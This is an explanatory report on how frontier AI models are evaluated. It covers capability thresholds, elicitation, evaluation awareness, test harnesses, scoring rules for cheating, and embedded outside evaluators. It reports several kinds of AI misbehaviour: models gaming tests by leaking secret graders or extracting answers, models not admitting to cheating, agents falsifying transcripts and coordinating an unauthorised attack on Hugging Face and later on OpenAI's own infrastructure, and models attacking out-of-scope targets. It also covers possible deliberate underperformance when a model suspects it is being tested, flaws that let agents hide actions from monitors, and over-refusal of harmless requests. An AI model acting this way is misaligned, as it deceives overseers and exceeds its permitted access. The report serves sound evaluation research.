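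Outsiders have seen some of this evidence. METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release, and it rediscovered four of the five main insights in an unpublished piece of machine-learning research, compared with two for an earlier model, Opus 4.6. They also found it poor at judging which ideas were good. METR's later tests of Mythos 5 were consistent with Anthropic's finding that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace. But that finding covers a recent period when researchers were using older models, so it can go out of date quickly. Less than two months after releasing Opus 5.5, Anthropic warned investors that AI might soon dramatically accelerate its progress.

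### Thirty failures

Astra's attack on the browser settled the question of whether it could break into that browser. A failed attempt would have settled much less.

Suppose testers give Tamarind's new model 30 independent attempts at a dangerous task, and it fails every time. They can say with 95 percent confidence only that the model's success rate is below about 10 percent. After n attempts that all fail, this upper limit is the success rate p at which (1 − p)^n equals 5 percent, which is roughly 3/n when n is large. The same calculation applies when an auditor samples 30 projects and finds none mislabelled.

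The remaining uncertainty matters because a person can try more than once. The last column of the table gives the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts if the true success rate is the highest one consistent with the test results.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance of a success in 20 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35% | Over 99% |
| 30 | 10% | 86% |
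| 100 | 3% | 45% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

Irregular's seven hardest challenges are in the first row. Astra failed all seven, but if they are typical of such targets, it might still be able to solve about a third of such targets in general. So Irregular's result doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding, and it would have been weak support for the opposite finding.

A low success rate is more reassuring for some dangers than for others. A hacker can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked, and can easily try again if it hasn't. Someone trying to grow a pathogen may need weeks to discover a mistake, so 20 attempts could take years.

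Developers can easily run hundreds of attempts at a task that takes minutes. Astra's attack on the public version of the browser took 41 hours, so 300 such attempts would take about 17 months if OpenAI ran them one after another. OpenAI could run many at once, but experts would have to supervise all of them.

The calculation also assumes the attempts are independent. Thirty attempts with the same badly written prompt may all fail for the same reason, in which case they provide little more evidence than one attempt. However many attempts the testers make, the result applies only to the prompts, tools and time limits they tried.

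### Why a model may score too low

Test results also depend on elicitation, or how hard the testers try to bring out a model's abilities. OpenAI says all its test results are lower bounds, because better prompts, extra training or longer runs could reveal more. Time alone can change the result. OpenAI's experts would have recorded a failure on the browser test if they had stopped it after 24 hours.

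One of the biology tests that OpenAI is retiring shows how uninformative a low score can be. Each question offered five protein designs, exactly one of which worked, so random guessing would presumably have scored about 20 percent. Sol scored 7.6 percent and Astra scored zero. Astra's score was far below the 30 percent bar, but a score below chance suggests that something other than a lack of biological knowledge was holding the model back. OpenAI also found a flaw that could raise scores, since some unfinished versions of its models had worked out from a label in the test files that each question had a single right answer.

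Outside testers often have the same difficulty eliciting a model's full capabilities, and less time to do it than developers have. METR and Epoch AI had so little time with Mythos Preview that their results are also a lower bound on its capabilities. For Opus 5, thezvi argued that weak elicitation had made the model look less capable than it was.

More elicitation doesn't always raise the score. On the protein-function test, the ordinary version of Astra scored 0.40 and the version without refusal training scored 0.35. If testers try several methods and none raises the score, that is some evidence that the score is near the model's real limit.

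A model can also score low because it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, found that in 41 percent of samples Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 28 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. The figure was 51 percent when Astra was set to reason for as long as possible. Apollo had only three days, and concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra either way.

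Counting how often a model says it is being tested can miss many cases where it recognizes a test. Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, made fewer such remarks than Opus 4.5 had in late 2025. But Anthropic, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, found that the newer model could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. Anthropic and thezvi both thought this wasn't distorting the results much at that point.

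Developers can partly check whether a model's suspicion of being tested has distorted the results by excluding tasks where it showed that suspicion. In a simulation of 54,000 coding tasks, Astra took 53 percent fewer seriously unwanted actions than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown signs of suspecting a test, Astra took about 57 percent fewer, so its better behaviour didn't seem to depend on openly expressed suspicion. This method can't exclude tasks where a model suspected a test but didn't show it.

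These results are about how models behave, which is easier to fake than ability. A model can't fake breaking into a browser, but it could fail on purpose, so evaluation awareness casts doubt mainly on findings that a model is below a threshold. None of these results shows that Astra or any Claude model deliberately failed a capability test on its own initiative.

### Assuming that a threshold has been crossed

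A developer that can't rule out a danger can act as if the danger were real. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help with biological weapons, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards its policy reserved for that case, according to Anthropic's *System card* (2025). OpenAI has done the same in biology. In late 2025, it also began to plan as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity, and it first treated a released model that way in February 2026.

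In precautionary classification, a developer treats a model as above the danger threshold when it cannot rule that out. The developer then does not have to prove that the model lacks a dangerous capability, and safeguards can be ready before anyone is sure they are needed. This is also a reasonable response to statistical uncertainty, since conclusive tests may take longer than the developer is willing to wait.

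Users bear some of the burden. SecureBio found that Astra's biological safeguards refused 83 percent of the requests they were meant to refuse, up from 66 percent for Sol, but also blocked nearly 5 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent. The public also learns less from the statement "We are treating this model as High," because it could describe a model slightly below the threshold or one far above it.

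The bigger limitation is that a developer can't practically assume a model has crossed a threshold unless it has the safeguards that threshold requires. OpenAI already had safeguards for the High level in biology, so treating Astra as High changed little. It was only beginning to prepare for the Critical level and was still working out which safeguards that would require, so treating Astra as Critical in biology would presumably have delayed the release. Anthropic likewise has to rule out its equivalent threshold, CB-2, because it can't easily assume that its models have crossed it. Developers therefore depend most on negative findings at the highest thresholds, where a mistake would do the most harm.

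### How the policies word their thresholds

The two companies' thresholds for biology are similar, and all of their thresholds depend on words that the developer has to interpret.

| Threshold | What has to be true | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology | The model gives novices meaningful help with known threats | How much help is meaningful |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons | How much help is significant |
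| OpenAI, Critical in biology | The model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without people | How much help, and how new the threat must be |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | The model significantly helps with new kinds of weapon | How much faster than unaided experts |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | The model develops working remote attacks on well-defended systems, or meaningfully helps with complex, stealthy intrusions | Which systems are well defended |
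| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | The model breaks into many hardened critical systems alone, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | How many systems, and how hardened |
| Anthropic, AI research | AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of research | How to measure the pace, and for how long |

Suppose two developers, Tamarind and Juniper, both set their danger threshold at "significant" help to novices, without defining the term, and test the same model on the same volunteers. In the test, 20 percent of the novices complete a laboratory task without the model, and 30 percent complete it with the model. Tamarind calls the help significant because the success rate rose by half, while Juniper says it isn't because 70 percent still failed. Both have followed their policies, and an auditor with full access to the data couldn't say which was right.

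OpenAI publishes numerical bars for its tests, which let outsiders see how close Astra came to them. But it describes the bars as indicative, so a score above or below one doesn't settle whether a model is below the threshold. Anthropic's research threshold also includes a number, but nobody can directly measure how much of a company's progress AI has caused.

Under the third version of its policy, Anthropic also relies less on yes-or-no decisions about whether a model has passed a particular threshold, according to *Section 2*. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, which it says goes beyond the tests of dangerous abilities in its system cards. In these reports, the company can be more honest about uncertainty than it can with a verdict of "below", but they also make it harder for an outsider to show that it has broken a rule.

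### The case for leaving the decision to developers

A fixed rule would sometimes have given the wrong answer about Astra. Its perfect score on ExploitBench came partly from memorization, and its zero on the protein test probably understated its ability. Somebody has to be able to disregard a bad test, and the developer's staff usually know the most about what went wrong. They can read the model's full reasoning, test versions without refusal training, and examine details that would be dangerous to publish.

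Developers can also act quickly. Within a day of concluding that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, OpenAI announced this, and it was already restricting work on the model. An outside body that needed a month to review the evidence would have decided after Astra's release. The cybersecurity decision also shows that a developer can use its discretion to be stricter than its policy clearly requires, even when that delays its own product.

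That example is weaker than it looks, because a Critical rating in cybersecurity also advertises the model to customers who want to find flaws in their own software, whereas few customers would pay for a model that was Critical in biology. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's old policy, under which a high rating could have forced a pause, suggests that companies can also use their discretion to rate a model lower. They have the most discretion on tests whose thresholds they set themselves. OpenAI says that it started replacing its old biology tests before it began testing Astra, and expects to change the new tests and their thresholds as it learns more.

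A developer could keep its discretion and still make its decisions easier to check. Before testing a model, it could publish the test thresholds, the number of attempts and the time allowed for each, and then explain any decision that departs from them. Tamarind could still decide that a test was broken, but it would have to say so when everyone already knew which result it had promised to take seriously.

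## Outside measurements that gave different answers for the same model

Publishing a test threshold in advance does little to establish whether a model has crossed it if competent testers can get scores on either side. In June 2026, METR produced three estimates of the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same test, and the highest was more than 20 times the lowest.

### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

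METR wanted to find the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR works this out by giving a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. A model with a horizon of 11 hours can complete about half of the tasks that take a person 11 hours, however long the model takes.

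Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

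The estimate depended on what METR did with those runs.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is far longer than the tasks in the test, so it is mostly extrapolation.

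Counting cheating as failure makes sense because a model that copies the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task. But this rule can underrate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if there had been no bug to exploit. Counting cheating as success can overrate it, although finding the bug also takes skill, which would be useful for hacking. Leaving the runs out is a compromise that works only if the model cheats about equally often on tasks it could have solved and tasks it couldn't. It also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

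An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose testers give Tamarind's model ten runs at each of four task lengths.

| Time a person needs | Honest successes | Cheating | Honest failures | Success rate if cheating is failure | If left out | If success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 4 | 2 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
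| 64 hours | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10% | 25% | 70% |

The horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50 percent. If cheating counts as failure, the horizon is about 10 hours (between 4 and 16). If the testers leave out the cheating, it is about 28 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate never falls to 50 percent, so the testers can say only that the horizon is longer than 64 hours.

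The middle estimate is also fragile, because only four of the 64-hour runs are left. If one of the three honest failures had been a success, the estimate would have risen from 28 hours to 64. Under METR's usual rule, the same change would have left the estimate at about 10 hours.

Even so, METR did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's own measurement couldn't support this conclusion, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent of OpenAI than one based on a successful measurement would have been.

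### Counting the cheating

Testers can also disagree about how much a model cheats. Sol stood out in METR's tests but not in cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found that every model it checked tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 percent of runs, Sol in 12.6 percent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent, according to The Decoder.

The two organisations used different tasks and slightly different definitions. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any action outside the task's scope, or against its rules, that the model takes as a shortcut to its goal. For example, attacking a machine that isn't the target would count. METR adds that the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so one model could have quite different rates in two well-run tests.

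AISI used another AI model to search the transcripts for cheating, and it treats the rates it found as lower bounds. Asking the models couldn't replace this search, because they didn't reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI staff also read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result. A tester short on time might skip that step and report a higher score for the same model.

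### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores on one day

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, the non-profit ARC Prize published two scores for it on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal, and it scores higher if it uses fewer moves.

The results differed because of the harness, the software that shows the model each position, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it summarizes the game when the record gets too long.

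ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

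The harness affected Astra's results more than reasoning effort did. Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The 99.9 percent run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July, after Sol scored only 7.8 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of moves passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest ones. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI uses these settings in its own products.

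ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models because it gives every model the same simple interface. But identical conditions aren't necessarily equally hard for every model. A model trained to build on its earlier reasoning probably loses more when the harness deletes that reasoning. ARC Prize now reports both scores, clearly labelled, which seems right because they measure different things. The higher score is more relevant to customers deciding what Astra can do in OpenAI's products and to anyone worried about misuse of those products.

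Scores are easily repeated without the name of the harness that produced them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent, still an eightfold improvement.

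OpenAI investigated Sol's score because it looked embarrassingly low. In a test of dangerous abilities, the same fault could go unnoticed because a low score would make the model look safe.

### Tests with the safeguards off

The tested model may also differ from the one people can use. For example, AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation with its cyber classifiers switched off. The model completed attacks on software outside the test's scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

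AISI again disabled safeguards for a test it published on 1 December, in which models had to take over a simulated company network called Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while Sol always failed. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

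Both can be true because AISI measured what the model could do and OpenAI described what it lets customers do. AISI's measurement matters more if someone steals the model or gets around its safeguards, while OpenAI's description matters more for ordinary misuse.

Other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that no security team was responding to the intrusion, that AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and that a mistake in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems more easily than intended. But AISI thinks a bigger budget or a human helper could have improved the results. It calls them a minimum for what the models can do, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Calling them a minimum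 is reasonable for this network, but a real one with alert defenders could be harder to attack.

### Rivals as testers

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of its own safety filters so that the other could complete the tests.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models alongside Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for behaviour such as helping with crimes, flattering users and resisting shutdown. In the largest part of the work, a version of Claude played the user in thousands of simulated conversations, and Claude then scored the models' behaviour.

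In their joint safety tests, Anthropic and OpenAI found no model from either company to be severely misaligned. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models, though it refused harmless requests more often. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, including for drugs and bombs. Every model except o3 was prone to some flattery or excessive agreement. In OpenAI's half of the tests, both Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models resisted attempts to talk them out of their safety rules, while GPT-4.1 was more vulnerable, according to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025).

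Anthropic's praise for o3 is fairly credible because it came from a competitor, but the comparison was uneven. Anthropic ran its own models without extended thinking, the setting that lets them reason at length, while o3 is built to reason. It left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because that model didn't work well with Anthropic's tools. Claude also scored other Claude models, although it usually couldn't identify which model it was scoring. Bowman and colleagues therefore reported broad impressions and avoided precise numerical comparisons.

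The results were also somewhat out of date by the time the companies published them, because OpenAI had already released GPT-5, which it said was substantially better on problems such as flattery (OpenAI, 2025). The exercise mostly tested how models behave, so it could not confirm that any of them was below a capability threshold.

Companies publish scores for each other's models more often, usually in the charts that advertise a new model. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) compares the scores OpenAI reported for Claude models with Anthropic's own on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests programming and other work at a computer's command line. OpenAI reported 84.3 percent for Mythos 5, and Anthropic reported 88.0. For Opus 4.8, OpenAI reported 78.9 percent and Anthropic reported 82.7. OpenAI reported 88.8 percent for its own model, Sol, which put Sol 4.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on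 OpenAI's figures but 0.8 points ahead using Anthropic's score for Mythos 5.

OpenAI's score for Opus 4.8 matches the one on the benchmark's official leaderboard. Anthropic's higher scores came from a different harness, and the leaderboard shows how much the harness can affect a score. The difference between the two companies' scores therefore doesn't show that OpenAI tested Claude unfairly.

| Model | In its developer's harness | In Terminal-Bench's own harness |
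|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% |

GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead when each company uses its own harness, and Fable 5 is ahead when both models use the same one. Terminal-Bench's margins of error are about two points, so neither lead is strong evidence that one model is better. *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, from the outside tester Vals AI, uses the benchmark's own harness for its three top models. Its October scores were 87.6 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 87.3 percent for Astra, which is practically a tie.

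The benchmark also changes, so scores from versions 3.0 and 4.0 can't be compared directly. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, after its makers removed eight from version 3.0 and revised 20 others, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. Each task is worth about 1.5 points, so if a rival reported 57.9 percent for a model and an independent tester reported 60 percent, the gap would be less than a task and a half, which would be no reason to suspect the rival of misreporting.

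A company has little reason to get the best score it can from a competitor's model on a benchmark that customers read. The incentive would be reversed for dangerous abilities. Juniper would want to show that Tamarind's supposedly safe model can help someone grow a pathogen, and it would keep trying after Tamarind's own testers had stopped. Rivals could therefore be useful for testing claims about capability limits, provided that someone else checked their successes.

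### What two testers have to agree on

Suppose Tamarind reports that its model can reliably complete hacking tasks that take a person two hours, and an outside tester says 14 hours. They may simply have set different limits on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Testers usually limit how many a model can use, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million increased the estimated length of the cyber tasks that the best models could reliably complete in its tests from roughly two hours to 14. A low limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those matter most for a claim about the limits of a model's ability.

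AISI's figures are also 80 percent horizons, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five. They would be longer at METR's 50 percent success rate, so Tamarind and its tester have to use the same rate as well as the same budget.

They also need to run the same version of the model on the same version of the tasks, with the same safeguards on or off and the same harness, reasoning effort, number of attempts and instructions. Government testers have specified much of this for years. Before giving any scores for OpenAI's o1, US AISI (2024), the American government's testing institute, described the agent's design, the number and cost of attempts, and the model's settings in a joint report with its British counterpart.

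Scoring rules have to cover runs that go wrong because of cheating, refusals or interruptions. GPT-6 Astra, for example, refused to answer the biology questions. On Zero Energy, AISI excluded a run that an infrastructure fault cut short, so Astra's record is 11 out of 11. It would be 11 out of 12 if that run counted.

Agreeing on all this makes two scores comparable but not necessarily accurate. METR already had a rule for handling cheating when it tested Sol, but it didn't trust the result. A standard rule can even distort comparisons between models. If Tamarind's and Juniper's models are equally able but Tamarind's cheats more, counting cheating as failure will make Tamarind's look weaker.

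If testers publish the outcome of every run, as in the invented table of 40 runs, anyone can recalculate the result under a different cheating rule. But to find out what the model would have done with ten times the budget or a better memory, testers would have to run it again. The parties should therefore take most care over the budget, the harness and the version of the model. They still have to name the scoring rule before they see the results, because otherwise Tamarind could pick 10 hours when it wanted to look safe and 64 when it wanted to impress customers.

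## Embedded evaluators, the White House Accord and audit laws

Even a perfectly specified test shows only what a model does, so outsiders need a company's records and a chance to question its staff to learn what the company knew and how it responded. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, got some access to both after the July attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had been messaging one another on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

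### Six days inside OpenAI

Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and that they spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers.

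They got much of this by asking for it. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. To check that set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity. An auditor of compute logs could use the same method, sampling entries from one record and looking for their matches in another.

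The investigators found that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. Some had also learned to falsify their transcripts, so that the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained such fakes. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious fakes but couldn't rule out subtler ones.

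The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens, even though about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

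The larger gaps came from the agreed scope. OpenAI set the dates, and the agreement covered seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. It excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The investigation stopped at 13 July, although the agents went on to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure after that date. The report is good evidence of what the agents did that week but offers little on whether OpenAI had been careless, which a regulator would probably most want to know.

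OpenAI paid no fee, but it gave the investigators free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. It could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It removed some details of how the main model was trained and limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

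METR and Redwood had less freedom in a separate, overlapping exercise at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, and that the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

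### Badges and laptops

Both exercises were temporary and needed OpenAI's agreement. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that frontier developers permanently give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Evaluators would then already be on site when something went wrong and wouldn't have to wait for an invitation. Anthropic committed to doing this whatever its rivals did. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

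Anthropic put its plan into effect on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish its findings about risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built.

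METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two tiers below it. Evaluators in the lowest, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and don't need permission. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with Accenture and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

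The limits on redaction evidently didn't apply to METR's later assessment of Anthropic's research speed, from which the company removed most of the key evidence.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

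Apollo has published its terms in the most detail. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence behind their conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, but OpenAI wouldn't confirm it and Apollo couldn't find it in the logs, Apollo could only report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions.

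| Evaluator and task | What it may publish | Whether it may discuss redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face attack | A full report, after OpenAI's redactions | Yes |
| METR and Redwood, OpenAI's monitoring | A broad summary | No |
| METR, embedded at Anthropic | Its own assessments, without approval | Yes |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Only what Anthropic permits | Not stated |
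| Apollo, embedded at OpenAI | Two reports, after OpenAI's redactions | Yes |

An evaluator's right to discuss redactions is important because a reader who knows that a company removed the evidence for one conclusion can give that conclusion less weight. If the evaluator must keep quiet about the removal, the reader can't tell a complete report from a selective one.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

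Critics doubt that OpenAI's programme amounts to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow. She said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Real employees don't work under such rules, and staff who worry about a project are presumably less likely to say so if the company will hear about the conversation.

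OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Assessors can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but agreed that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. That seems right. OpenAI has real reasons for caution, since an evaluator could take its methods to a rival, and METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. But Altman could have foreseen this in September, when he made the promise without mentioning approved lists.

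Anthropic's programme is closer to what Amodei proposed, but it is small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, so some things would go unreviewed. Anthropic also has about 30,000 AI agents, or 5,000 for each evaluator. The evaluators will need AI to read most of the records, with the same drawbacks as in the Hugging Face investigation.

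John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more positive and hoped the practice would become standard. The two views are compatible because six people can find problems a company has missed, even though they can't certify that it is safe. Two researchers found such problems at OpenAI in three weeks.

No embedded evaluator seems to have the power to stop anything. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, but those inspectors report to an authority that can issue orders, while METR reports to Anthropic and the public. If METR concluded during a training run that the run was dangerous, it could warn Anthropic and publish its findings, but Anthropic could continue the run.

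A veto would have drawbacks too. It would give an unelected private organisation control over a very valuable product, and companies would be much warier about which evaluators they let in. A more modest rule might require the company's board to meet and respond in writing within a few days of a serious warning. Companies could adopt this rule without new legislation.

### The White House Accord

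On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company committed to set up internal controls on its models, form an internal team to monitor their safety, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board review whether it was complying.

The Accord names no auditor and has no legal force. It also lacked firm dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of what they agreed.

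| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Hold a meeting of the independent board committee | 31 January 2027 |

LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls these deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. The Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the Accord "nonbinding". That description fits the evidence better, since even the White House says only that the companies "will aim" to hold the board meetings on time.

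The dates are still an improvement on the 2023 commitments, because by February anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is, though the answer may not mean much. The White House describes the auditor's job as being to "monitor model safety", and a company could meet the deadline by hiring either six people with access to its offices or a consultant who reads its policies once a year.

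OpenAI says that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the Accord, and thezvi thinks the assessments plausibly satisfy those commitments. If so, the Accord requires less than Altman promised 17 days before it was signed. The Accord may matter more for the other four companies. Google and Meta have at least some experience with such scrutiny. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, both let METR test internal models for a report in the spring, as did Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control over the report.

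### An industry body and a royal reception

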